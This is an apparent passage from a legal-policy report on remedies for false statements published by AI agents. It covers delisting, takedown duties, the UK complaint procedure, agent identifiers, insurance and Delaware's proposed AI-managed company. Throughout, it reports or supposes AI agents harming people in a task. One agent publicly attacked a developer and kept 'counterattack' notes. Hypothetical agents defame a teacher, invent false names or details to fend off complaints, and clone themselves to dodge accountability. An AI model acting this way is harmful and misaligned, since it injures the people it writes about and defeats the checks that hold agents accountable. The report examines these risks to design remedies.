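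Holmen has a claim over the murder story on either view, because even the Hamburg authority accepts that people can demand correction or erasure of a chatbot's output. He needs the EDPB's view only if he wants the regulator to act on the model itself. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* explains that, on that view, an authority can go as far as ordering a developer to erase training data or retrain the model.

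Whether a model contains personal data could matter more to someone who downloads one to run an agent. In the view of Hamburg's data protection authority, merely storing the model does not involve personal data, and the person's duties begin when the agent writes about somebody. The EDPB would expect anyone who is subject to the GDPR and uses a model containing personal data to check first whether its developer obtained that data lawfully. A man with a blog about local schools is unlikely to check, and he would have trouble finding out if he tried.

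## Removing results from a name search: Google Spain and the right to delisting

Holmen wants OpenAI to change what its model produces about him. European law also has an older and more modest remedy, which leaves a page online but removes it from the results of searches for a person's name. It came from a dispute over two newspaper notices.

In 1998 the Barcelona newspaper *La Vanguardia* published notices that named Mario Costeja González in a forced sale of property to recover social security debts. The newspaper later put the notices online, and a Google search for his name still turned them up years after he had dealt with the debts. In 2009 he asked the newspaper to remove them, but it refused because the law had justified publishing them. The next year he complained to the Spanish data protection authority, which rejected his complaint against the newspaper and upheld the one against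 Google, according to Digital Watch's *Google Spain SL and Google Inc. v. Agencia Española*.

Google challenged the decision, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in Costeja's favour in *Google Spain* on 13 May 2014. The Court reasoned that a search engine, unlike a newspaper, gathers personal data from many pages, and that a search for a name turns the data into a profile that few people could otherwise put together. Google is responsible for that use of the data, so a person can ask Google directly to remove a link. Google may have to do so even if the page is true and lawful, when the information is "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant, or excessive".

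In Europe, Ruth Calder could ask Google to delist the link without first finding the agent's operator or persuading the host. In the United States, Section 230 would almost certainly defeat a claim against Google over the same link.

### How a request works

Only individuals can apply, and they need a connection to an EU country, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway or Switzerland. Britain kept a similar right after it left the EU. On Google's form, the applicant lists the exact web addresses to delist, explains why, and gives the name people search for. Google's *Right to be forgotten overview* says a person will review each request.

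Under the GDPR, people can object to a search result because of their particular situation, and the search engine must then show compelling grounds for keeping it, usually freedom of expression and information. According to the EDPB's factsheet for search companies, *Search engine delisting* (2026), a search engine should, for example, delist a staff directory that still includes someone who left the firm ten years ago, but may keep an article about a senior official's recent corruption scandal.

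Google also considers the source of the information. It gives weight to a government's or a journalist's decision to publish something, which should help Calder because no person decided to publish the post about the trip fund. But Google is more reluctant to delist information about how people do their jobs. Parents have an interest in knowing whether a teacher steals, so Google could reasonably refuse if the story were true and recent. Calder's request therefore depends on showing that the story is false.

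Google emails its decision, with a brief explanation if it refuses. The applicant can then complain to a data protection authority or go to court. In October 2026 a court in Milan ruled on a collective case brought by members of the Italian association Algopolio. Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process* reported that the court thought Google relied too heavily on standardised, automated responses. Sky TG24's *Diritto all'oblio, Tribunale Milano accoglie azione contro Google* (2026) reported that Google had until 15 November to change its procedure and give reasons for refusals. Google said that it would appeal and that dedicated staff examine every case. The court and Google could both be right if staff make the decisions but use templates to send them. Algopolio's president said applicants must now be able to submit supporting documents, which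 would matter to Calder because her best evidence is a letter from her old school.

### Proof without a lawsuit

Google admits that it is badly placed to judge whether a claim is true, because it can't call witnesses or take sworn evidence. It gives a lot of weight to court judgments. But if applicants needed a judgment, someone attacked by an anonymous agent couldn't get the results delisted, because there would be nobody to sue.

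The CJEU dealt with this problem in *TU and RE v. Google* (2022). Two managers of a group of investment companies asked Google to delist articles that criticised the group's business. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that search engine operator must de-reference information* (2022), the articles also suggested that the pair were living in luxury on other people's money. Critics had accused the website that published the articles of posting negative reports about companies and offering to delete them for a fee. Google refused, partly because it didn't know whether the articles were accurate.

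The CJEU's press release *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2022) sets out the rule. Applicants must show that the information, or a significant part of it, is manifestly inaccurate. They only have to provide evidence that they can reasonably be expected to find, and Google can't normally insist on a judgment against the website. If the evidence is good enough, Google must delist the page. If the evidence doesn't make the inaccuracy obvious, Google may refuse, and it doesn't have to investigate for itself. The applicant can then ask a regulator or a court to investigate. Once Google knows about those proceedings, it must warn users that the page's accuracy is disputed.

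This suits a post by an anonymous agent well. MJ Rathbun's operator came forward only anonymously, and trying to identify the operator through subpoenas could take months and fail. Calder could send Google the school's letter on the day she found the post. The Court's rule also works better here than the one proposed by its adviser, Advocate General Giovanni Pitruzzella, who wanted the search engine to start a quick debate with whoever had published the page. An agent could reply to Google within seconds and invent more details to defend its post.

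A letter confirming that Calder left for a job nearer home does not prove that nobody stole from the trip fund, so she should also ask the school to confirm that no money went missing. Scott Shambaugh would have more difficulty, because nobody can show that "ego and insecurity" is manifestly inaccurate. He would have to rely on the general balance between privacy and public interest. The two managers lost their claim over the articles when their case returned to Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2023, because they had not given Google enough proof. They won only on the preview photographs, which Google had shown without the articles they came from.

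### How often Google agrees

By 16 February 2025, Google had received 1,728,375 requests to delist 6,809,234 web addresses, according to its *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*. It had delisted 3,028,798 addresses, or 51.3% of those it had decided on. That percentage excludes about 900,000 addresses whose requests were still pending or needed more information. In the last year of these figures, people asked Google to delist roughly 68,000 addresses a month.

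Polskie Radio reports that people in Poland made nearly 24,200 delisting requests in 2025, up from about 13,800 the year before. Most were about links to false content, and Google approved about half.

The most detailed study is *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* by Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues (2019), who worked at Google. They could see records that outsiders can't, but they also had an interest in how the results looked. They examined 3,231,694 web addresses that 502,648 requesters asked Google to delist between May 2014 and May 2019. Google delisted 44.5%. The rate ranged from 3% to 100% depending on the kind of information, and differed greatly between political material and medical details. One thousand requesters, many of them law firms and reputation management companies, accounted for 16% of the addresses. Bursztein reports in a blog post that the average decision took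 85 days in 2014 and 6 days in 2019.

These figures are a poor guide to Calder's chances. Google's reviewers sorted pages into categories such as crime, professional wrongdoing and personal information, but had no category for false statements. The two categories about wrongdoing covered convictions, acquittals and exonerations, so an invented theft that never reached a court fits neither. Her request might do better than average because she has documents, or worse because it concerns her work.

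### Tracing a delisted page back to a person

A delisted page stays online, so someone may be able to work out what Google removed and who asked for it. Minhui Xue and colleagues showed how in *The Right to Be Forgotten in the Media* (2016). They started with 283 pages that British news organisations had identified as delisted. Google had told the publishers about the delistings, but not who had applied. The researchers searched for the people named in the articles. If a search for someone's name failed to bring up an article it should have found, that person had probably applied. They identified 80 applicants, and in a separate test they found two delisted pages that nobody had reported.

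An agent could run the same comparison on thousands of names. Google has since made the first step harder by no longer telling publishers which pages it has delisted. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Removed Details From Right To Be Forgotten EU Takedown Notices* reported in February 2024 that the change followed a Swedish court ruling. But anyone can still compare search results from Europe with those from the United States. Such comparisons are a bigger problem for someone with an old conviction than for Calder, who can show that the story was false. Costeja's debts are now known around the world because of his case.

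### One post and five copies, seen from Paris and Chicago

The French data protection authority, the CNIL, wanted Google to delist pages worldwide and fined it €100,000 in 2016 for refusing. In *Google v. CNIL* (2019), the CJEU held that EU law requires delisting only on a search engine's versions for EU countries. The search engine must also discourage people in the EU from reaching the links through other versions. The Court left national courts and regulators free to order worldwide delisting after weighing the rights on both sides.

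Suppose Calder works in Paris, and five other blogs have copied the post about the trip fund. A delisting request covers specific web addresses, so she has to list all six. Suppose Google agrees to delist all of them for searches on her name.

A head teacher in Paris who searches for "Ruth Calder" no longer sees any of the six pages. All six may still appear in a search for the name of Calder's old school and "trip fund theft", because the delisting applies only to searches for her name. A head teacher in Chicago who searches for "Ruth Calder" can still see all six, because Google doesn't apply European delistings outside Europe. That would be a serious gap if Calder were applying to schools in the United States.

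If a seventh copy appears, Calder has to find it and apply again. If agents published one new copy every day and Google took six days to decide on each, as it did on average in 2019, about six copies would be visible at any time, even if she reported each one immediately. She would also have to apply separately to Bing and every other search engine that shows the post.

### Whether delisting reaches AI answers

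The head teacher in Paris might also see an AI Overview. Google had launched AI Overviews and AI Mode in France by August 2026, when French news publishers complained about them to the competition authority (PPC Land, 2026). It isn't publicly known whether a summary can still use a page that Google has delisted for the searched name. The EDPB factsheet covers only links, and Google's explanation of its procedure doesn't mention AI answers.

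The closest evidence concerns sites that Google penalises by removing them completely from its index. These sites used to remain in AI Overviews for a few days, but Search Engine Roundtable reports that tests by Glenn Gabe, a search consultant, suggest this delay has gone. A page delisted for a name, however, stays in the index for other searches, so Google's software could still find the post about Calder unless Google also blocked it as a source for summaries about her.

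The legal argument that Google has to do this is strong. *Google Spain* depended on the profile that a name search creates, and a written summary creates one more directly than a list of links. If the summary could repeat the delisted post, the head teacher in Paris would still read the accusation. The Munich and Aachen courts also treated AI text as Google's own, so Calder could demand that Google erase the summary itself. No court appears to have decided whether a delisting request alone covers the summary, so she should complain about both the six addresses and the wording of the summary.

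A delisting by Google does not bind other companies, whose chatbots may search a different index. A chatbot may also have learned the story in training, and *What Should LLMs Forget* (2025) points out that a developer can't remove it from a model as simply as Google removes an entry from its index.

### Google's own policies and court orders outside Europe

Canada may be moving towards a similar right. In August 2025 its Privacy Commissioner found that Google had broken federal privacy law by continuing to show certain articles about a person's dropped criminal charge in searches for that person's name. The person reported social stigma, lost job opportunities and a physical assault, according to Karadeglija's *Google sued by Canada’s privacy watchdog over ‘right to be forgotten’* (2026). The commissioner can't issue binding orders, so the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada asked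 the Federal Court to enforce its recommendations, as it announced on 28 August in *Notice of application filed with Federal Court* (2026). Quebec already lets people restrict the circulation of information that seriously injures their reputation.

The United States has no general right to delisting, and a law creating one might be unconstitutional. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), a federal court in New York held that the First Amendment protected a search engine's choices about which political material to show.

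Google removes some results voluntarily. Its policies cover personal contact details, bank account numbers, medical records and sexual images published without consent, among other things. They don't cover false accusations as such. The closest policy concerns sites that charge people to take material down. In 2021, after *New York Times* reporters investigated sites that published anonymous accusations and businesses that charged to remove them, Google introduced a further measure. Once someone reports an attack on such a site, Google can push similar pages down the results for that person's name.

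This approach protects a person rather than blocking particular addresses, so it would handle Calder's copies better than the European procedure. But it was designed for sites that demand money, and an agent's blog usually doesn't. Google can also change the policy at any time, and people whose requests it rejects have no regulator to complain to.

For most other accusations in the United States, Google asks for a court order. Calder would have to sue the operator, get a ruling that the post is defamatory, and send it to Google. Google may then delist the pages listed in the order, although under Section 230 it usually doesn't have to.

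Some people have forged court orders to get search results removed. Michael Arnstein, who ran a sapphire business in New York, won a genuine order over defamatory web pages. When he wanted more pages removed, he put a judge's signature on fake orders and sent them to Google. He was sentenced to nine months in prison in 2018. In 2019 CBS News reported finding more than 60 fraudulent orders among those sent to Google. Eugene Volokh's *Shenanigans* (2021) describes other tricks, including lawsuits against defendants who did not exist or had not written the posts.

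These frauds make it harder for honest people to use genuine orders, especially in cases involving agents. If the operator never responds, Calder will probably win by default, and an uncontested order looks much like one that a fraudster obtained against an invented defendant. She could reduce suspicion by sending Google her evidence and the case number, so that it can check the order with the court.

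### Objections from free expression

Critics argue that the CJEU hardly considered freedom of expression in *Google Spain*. It weighed the applicant's privacy against Google's economic interests and the public's interest in finding information, but gave little attention to publishers' interest in reaching readers. It also held that privacy usually prevails. Google, a private company, makes the first decision, normally without hearing from the publisher. It can face a regulator or a lawsuit if it wrongly refuses a request, while a publisher who doesn't know about a delisting can't challenge it.

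Google refuses nearly half of the addresses it considers, so these incentives have not led it to accept everything. But outsiders can't easily check whether it refuses the right ones, which is why a group of 80 academics asked Google for more data in 2015. Defenders of delisting also point out that a delisted page stays online. That helps a historian who knows what to look for, but few people who search for a name know which other words to try.

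Google warned that if France could order delisting worldwide, and so decide what people see in other countries, less democratic governments would demand the same power. Russia had already passed a delisting law in 2015. Limiting delisting to Europe therefore protects readers elsewhere, but it leaves Calder exposed in Chicago.

The case for delisting is much stronger when the text is false. Readers gain nothing from a made-up accusation of theft, and the CJEU held in *TU and RE* that freedom of expression cannot justify keeping a result when a significant part of its content is inaccurate. It is also unclear whose expression delisting would suppress if the agent's operator never read the post.

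The danger is that Google will often see only one side's documents when it judges whether a page is false. A teacher who really had stolen from a trip fund could send a forged letter, and the colleague who had exposed the theft might never learn that Google had delisted the page. Google could delist a page quickly when the evidence is strong, then give the publisher a chance to reply. That chance would protect human authors, even if an agent abused it. But telling the publisher would reveal that someone named on the page had complained, which is the kind of disclosure that Google stopped making after the Swedish ruling.

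## Remedies that could handle large numbers: the TAKE IT DOWN Act and proposals for agents

Google took six days on average to decide a delisting request in 2019, so someone can never catch up if agents copy a story about them every day. Most other remedies have the same weakness, because somebody has to notice each falsehood, find out who controls the page, and persuade that person or a court to act. That is tolerable for a few statements a year. If agents published thousands of false statements a week, a remedy would have to take very little time and money for each one, or stop the agent that writes them.

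### Forty-eight hours for an image

US law already has one fast removal procedure, in the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), but it covers only intimate images. The Act also makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. The word "knowingly" would probably protect an operator whose agent made and posted a fake without anyone knowing.

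The Act's second part applies regardless of anyone's state of mind. The person in the image sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image, gives contact details and briefly states a good-faith belief that it was published without consent. The platform has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. It isn't liable for removing an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful.

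The victim doesn't have to find the poster, prove carelessness or hire a lawyer, so the procedure works equally well whether a person or an agent posted the image. But it doesn't cover text. If an agent published a fake nude of Ruth Calder, the platform would have to delete it within two days, but Section 230 would let the platform leave up the story that she stole from a school trip fund indefinitely.

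The Federal Trade Commission began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May 2026, with a maximum penalty of $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026). The agency had already reminded at least 15 large companies of their duties, and on 20 May it warned 12 more (Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026). Those 12 were "nudify" sites, which use AI to undress people in photographs (JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites*, 2026). Federal prosecutors in New York also announced two arrests under the Act's criminal provisions.

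In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) advised people to complain on the agency's website if a platform had not removed their images within 48 hours. As of early December, the agency doesn't appear to have sued any platform under the Act. There also seem to be no public figures on how many requests platforms receive, so outsiders can't tell how often platforms meet the deadline.

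### What false notices would do

Congress could extend the 48-hour duty to libel by changing a few words, but the result would be much worse than the original. A moderator can usually see that a photograph shows a naked person, but can't tell from a post whether a teacher stole from a trip fund. A platform that risked a $53,088 fine by keeping the post and nothing by deleting it would delete it, whether or not the accusation was true. In *Zeran*, Judge Wilkinson had the same worry about making platforms liable for defamation once they were notified, even without fines.

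The Act is open to misuse even for images. Its removal procedure gives the person who posted an image no way to object and sets no penalty for false requests. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he was going to use the bill for himself, saying that nobody got treated worse online. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had campaigned for years for criminal laws against these images, warned that people would abuse the removal provision.

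Copyright law has dealt with this problem for longer. Since 1998, US hosts have been able to avoid liability for users' copyright infringements by promptly removing material after a notice. The rules include two safeguards that the TAKE IT DOWN Act lacks. The user can object, and the host may then restore the material unless the complainant sues. People can also claim damages from someone who knowingly sends a false notice.

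In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a sample drawn from 108 million copyright removal requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine by automated systems. In 4.2% of the sampled requests, the material plainly didn't match the copyrighted work. Another 28.4% raised other doubts about their validity. Users rarely objected, although they had the right to.

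Some false notices are deliberate. In 2023 Google sued two men, alleging that they had used about 65 accounts to send thousands of fraudulent copyright notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, largely to get competing shops' pages removed. An agent could do this with less human effort and vary the wording each time.

Libel notices would probably contain more errors than copyright notices, because a copyright notice points to an original that somebody can compare with the copy, and a libel notice often has nothing comparable. Even at the copyright error rates, 2,000 notices a week would include about 84 that were plainly wrong and 570 that were doubtful. Some of the doubtful notices would come from people trying to suppress true stories about themselves.

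### Asking the author first

England has a procedure meant for this difficulty. Section 5 of the Defamation Act 2013 gives a website operator, here the host, a defence if it did not post the statement itself. The host can lose that defence if the claimant cannot identify the poster and the host mishandles a proper complaint. The complaint must explain why the statement is defamatory and what is factually wrong with it.

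Regulations made the same year set out the steps. The host forwards the complaint to the poster within 48 hours, and the poster has five days to answer. If the poster agrees to removal or doesn't answer, the host must take the statement down within another 48 hours. The same applies if the reply leaves out the poster's full name and postal address or gives obviously false details. If the poster supplies those details and refuses removal, the post stays up. The complainant can then sue the poster, but must first get a court order for the name if the poster won't agree to release it.

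The host only has to check whether somebody will take responsibility for the statement, which a small company can do without deciding who is telling the truth. This is also close to the right test for a post that no human chose. An operator who has lost interest in an agent won't reply, so the post disappears after about nine days, while an operator who does reply gives Calder someone to sue.

Agents do weaken the procedure in one way, because an agent that handles its operator's email could answer every complaint within seconds. It could give an invented name with a real street address, which is not obviously false. Hosts could fix this by checking identity, but the regulations don't require it. The procedure may also suppress true accusations, because a human author who fears exposure may withdraw one rather than hand over a home address. There seems to be no public count of how often either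 happens. Hosts can skip the procedure and rely on another defence.

### Appeals outside court

The EU adds a cheap appeal after the host has decided. Under the Digital Services Act, users of larger platforms can take a disputed decision to an independent body certified by a national regulator. People who reported a post that the platform left up can also appeal this way. The body should normally decide within 90 days. The platform must take part in good faith but doesn't have to follow the decision.

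These bodies still handle few cases. According to the European Commission, they reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin received nearly 10,000 disputes in less than a year after opening but decided only about 1,500, partly because most fell outside its remit. It charges the platform €95 a case and the user €5.

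Users won 52% of appeals, which suggests that a second review is worth €95. It doesn't mean that platforms get half of their decisions wrong, since people appeal the ones that look wrong. Most disputes concern a platform's own rules on things like hate speech or nudity, and a reviewer can settle those by looking at the post. In a libel dispute, the reviewer has the same trouble as the moderator, because the post alone doesn't show whether its claims are true. Calder's dispute would depend on a letter from her old school.

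### Tying an agent to somebody

All these procedures deal with posts one at a time. Several proposals target the agent instead, so that one complaint could cover everything it has written.

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier, which people who deal with it could use to look up information such as its past incidents. Their *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes this from "identity binding", which links an agent's actions to a legally responsible person or company. Identity binding matters more to someone with a defamation claim, such as Calder, because she could use it to find out whom to sue. An identifier alone would show her only that the same agent had written forty other posts.

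Anyone can read a car's number plate, but only the authorities can connect it with an owner, and they need a reason. Similarly, a registry or the company that supplies the agent service could hold the operator's name and release it when a court is satisfied that the claim has some substance.

A weak form of this already exists. GitHub's terms allow automated accounts only if a human sets them up, accepts the terms and takes responsibility for what the account does. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, had a GitHub account, so nominally somebody had taken responsibility for it. But GitHub asks for an email address, not proof of identity. EU law is stricter with online marketplaces, which must collect a trader's name, address and identity document before the trader can sell. A host could apply the same check to any account that an agent runs.

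Operators could avoid identifiers by running an agent through an ordinary account and passing it off as human, and hosts would catch only some of these accounts. Identifiers would therefore work best if hosts and search engines gave unidentified automated accounts less reach, which would give honest operators a reason to register. Operators who want to defame people would still not register, but careless ones, as MJ Rathbun's seems to have been, might well do so.

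Duties on the suppliers of agent software face a similar problem. A company that runs agents on its own servers could keep logs, suspend an agent after a credible complaint and refuse operators who have repeatedly ignored complaints. But MJ Rathbun ran on free software and used models from several companies. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) suggests that companies providing computing power or online tools could impose conditions in such cases. For defamation, the most useful of these companies is the host, because a post needs a host for people to read it.

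The main objection is that US law protects anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. A registry of operators would also tempt governments and hackers, and a dissident who uses an agent to publish would have good reason to fear it. These objections are serious, but they would be weaker if the duty applied only to text that no person approved, because somebody who reads and approves a post is an author and could stay anonymous under the ordinary rules. However, it would be difficult to prove whether anybody had approved a post.

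Banning the tools outright would be harder to defend. Minnesota passed a law against "nudification" technology, and xAI has sued to block it. Masnick (2026) thinks such apps deserve public contempt but considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. A law that stopped agents from writing about named people would be even more overbroad, since it would cover match reports and election results.

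### Compulsory insurance

Finding the operator doesn't help much if the operator has no money. Several German states require every dog owner to carry liability insurance, because even a harmless-looking dog may bite and its owner may be unable to pay. Scholars have proposed requiring liability insurance for AI developers and operators too.

The premium would depend on how often agents cause losses. Suppose one agent in 10,000 each year leads to a successful claim like Calder's, with $44,000 in damages and $50,000 in defence costs. The insurer would need to charge $9.40 per agent a year, plus its overheads. If the rate were one in 100, it would need to charge $940, and most hobbyists would give up. That might be the right result if agents were that dangerous. An insurer could also charge operators less if they approve accusations before publication, which would encourage care without a new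 regulation.

Insurers, however, are moving away from covering AI. Since January 2026, standard wording from the insurance data company Verisk has let US insurers exclude generative AI from general business policies, including their libel cover. Claims Journal reported in July that insurers were increasingly interested in such exclusions. If cover becomes hard to buy, a law requiring it would amount to a ban for small operators. Insurance also pays only for claims that somebody can prove.

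### Delaware's company without a human manager

Delaware is considering a different way to give victims a defendant. A draft bill dated 2 June 2026, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), which an AI agent would manage and a single owner would fund. For the first 30 months, companies could form an AIC only inside a supervised trial. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported that the bill hadn't been introduced by 19 November, and Spotlight Delaware (2026) expects it to be introduced in 2027.

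Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that agents will do business regardless of the law, and that giving them a legal form creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and would help run the trial. Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing it. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* calls this arrangement the catch.

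If an AIC ran the blog about local schools, Calder could sue the company by name. She would deliver the papers to its registered agent, a firm with a staffed office in Delaware, which must pass them to the company and to a named human who represents the owner. Her complaint would no longer go only to an inbox that software reads. The AI manager would have to record every action it took, so she could find out how the trip fund story came about.

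The draft also addresses the problem that software has no state of mind. It presumes that the agent and the company know any fact the agent holds or could derive from its training, and that the agent intends the foreseeable results of its actions. If an AIC's agent kept notes like MJ Rathbun's about a "counterattack", they would be strong evidence against the company. Public figures could argue that the manager's knowledge satisfies the actual malice rule, since the manager is responsible for publishing. That argument would probably succeed only where the agent had the contradicting facts in front of it, because actual malice is a constitutional minimum and a state can't satisfy it by presuming knowledge that the agent merely could have worked out.

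In return, the owner gets a liability shield. The company's debts belong to the company alone, and the owner isn't liable for the agent's acts just because the agent was the owner's instrument, provided the company had enough capital at the time. The shield doesn't cover fraud, wilful violations of law, or letting the company do business that the owner knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. The bill's main drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that the shield is the incentive for joining the trial.

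For Calder this could be worse than present law, under which she can argue that the man who set up the blog was careless. She might keep that argument, because another clause preserves liability for the owner's own conduct, which seems to include giving an agent permission to publish accusations unread. The owner would reply that Calder was only relabelling the company's act. The definition of a wilful violation might also help her, because it covers someone who "should have known" that conduct was of a prohibited kind. If the owner received her school's letter and left the post up, it would be hard to deny that he should have known. Whether ordinary libel counts as a "violation of law" is unclear.

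It is also uncertain how much money she could collect. The Secretary of State would set the minimum capital, for which the draft gives no figure, and insurance is optional. The owner must keep topping the company up so that its assets exceed its liabilities, and creditors can enforce that duty. Read literally, the duty would oblige the owner to put in more money after a large libel judgment, so the company would give the owner little protection. Yet the clause on the owner's liability rules out payment "by way of contribution or otherwise", and a court would have to reconcile the two.

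Other parts of the draft do not cover strangers. The company must tell the businesses it deals with that it is a test, who owns it and where to complain, but it doesn't have to tell the people it writes about. The public filing names the owner, but in the trial the owner has to be another Delaware entity, and an ordinary Delaware limited liability company can be formed without publicly naming the people behind it. The state would hold more details but exempt them from public records requests.

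Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called the shield excessively generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents on 26 October and raised the possibility of federal limits on such plans. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports two researchers' warning that AI-run companies could escape accountability by cloning themselves. Delaware's draft would slow that down, since every AIC needs its own application and pays $1,000 a year in tax, and one AIC can't own another. But it wouldn't stop the software from copying itself outside the scheme. The scheme is also voluntary, and a pseudonymous hobbyist has no reason to apply.

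### Rulings on falsity, and corrections that travel

Many people who have been defamed want an official statement that the story is false more than they want money. In *The No-Money, No-Fault Libel Suit* (1988), Pierre Leval, the judge who had presided over General William Westmoreland's libel trial against CBS, proposed a way to get one. A plaintiff who gave up damages would not have to prove actual malice, only that the statement was false and defamatory. Leval reasoned that *Sullivan* was meant to protect the press from ruinous awards, so its actual malice rule was unnecessary when the plaintiff sought no money. No US state seems to have adopted the idea.

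This remedy suits agents well because courts would not have to decide what some person knew about words that no person chose, the question that makes these cases so hard. England already has something similar. Under the Defamation Act 1996, a judge can declare a statement false, order a correction and award up to £10,000 without a full trial if the defence has no realistic prospect of success.

Critics of Leval's idea worried that politicians would sue newspapers over every disputed story, because suits that don't require proof of fault are easier to win and still expensive to defend. In 1988 a group of experts convened by the Annenberg Washington Program responded by proposing that the loser pay the winner's legal fees. This worry is less pressing for an agent's post, since there is no reporter to wear down. The bigger danger is that the operator never appears and the judge hears only from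 the person who wants the story gone. Someone guilty could then obtain a ruling that a true accusation was false. The judge should at least require documents in every case and might appoint a lawyer to test them.

A ruling would then have to reach readers. One proposal is a public register of rulings that software can read. Search engines would have to label listed pages, and AI services would have to check the register before repeating a claim. Fact-checkers spent years tagging their articles in a similar way, using a standard format called ClaimReview, so that Google could show their verdicts in search results. Google's participation was voluntary, and it stopped showing the tags in 2025.

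A compulsory label would face a challenge under *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had attacked. A search engine would argue that a compelled label is no different. Its opponents could respond that the label reports a court's decision rather than the plaintiff's opinion, and that nobody mistakes it for Google's view. That argument is reasonable but not certain to win. AI summaries may not need a compelled label, because a developer notified of a ruling would find it very difficult to defend repeating the claim in its own words. European courts would have less trouble with labels, since Google must already warn users when a page is the subject of pending proceedings.

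The label should appear only beside the accusation. If a head teacher who had never heard of the trip fund searched for Calder and saw a banner stating that she did not steal from it, the correction would do some of the same damage as the accusation.

### Two hundred posts, fifty people, ten hosts

Suppose that one operator's agents publish 200 false posts about 50 people, four per person, spread evenly over ten hosts. The operator uses a pseudonym. The costs below are rough, and some of the rates are guesses.

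These estimates assume that writing a notice to a host, or a delisting request to Google, takes 20 minutes. For US lawsuits, they use the $405 federal filing fee in place of state fees and a lawyer's rate of $300 an hour, slightly below the averages that the legal software firm Clio has reported. They assume the lawyer spends 20 hours on a separate suit to identify the operator and win by default, 100 hours on a joint suit by all 50 plaintiffs, and five hours on an uncontested ruling on falsity. For the European appeals, they assume that hosts refuse half of the notices and that the Appeals Centre's fees apply.

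| Route | Steps | Cost to the 50 people | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 48-hour duty extended to libel | 200 notices | 67 hours | 2 days |
| UK procedure, if the operator is silent | 200 notices | 67 hours | about 9 days |
| EU dispute bodies | 200 notices, 100 appeals | 67 hours and €500 | up to 90 days after refusal; not binding |
| Delisting in Europe | 50 requests | 17 hours | about 6 days; posts stay online |
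| Separate US lawsuits | 50 suits | about $320,000 | months; hosts may ignore the result |
| One joint US lawsuit | 1 suit | about $30,000 | months; hosts may ignore the result |
| Rulings on falsity | 50 rulings | about $95,000 | weeks, with a suitable court |
| Identifier shared by all the posts | 1 complaint, 10 notices | under 4 hours | days |

The joint lawsuit costs about $600 a person, and separate lawsuits cost about $6,400 each. But the 50 people can sue together only if they know that one operator is behind all the posts. Without an identifier, they probably won't know this, and most of them won't know that the others exist.

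The identifier looks by far the best, partly because the example assumes that the agents carried one, that the supplier acted on a stranger's complaint, and that each host could find everything published under that identifier and was willing to delete it. If the operator used ten unregistered accounts, the 50 people would again need to send 200 notices.

If ten such campaigns ran every week, the victims would spend about 670 hours a week on notices, roughly the work of 17 full-time staff. European appeals would total 1,000 a week, or 26,000 in half a year. That is about 14 times the number of cases involving the three big platforms that all the dispute bodies reviewed in the first half of 2025.

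Victims could have their own agents find the posts and write the notices, which would cut most of those 670 hours, but hosts would still have to review each notice. If a moderator needs half an hour to read a notice and its supporting documents, one campaign takes 100 hours to review and ten take 1,000. A host can save that time by letting software decide or by deleting whatever anyone complains about, but people with something to hide would soon learn which hosts do this and could complain to get accurate posts removed.
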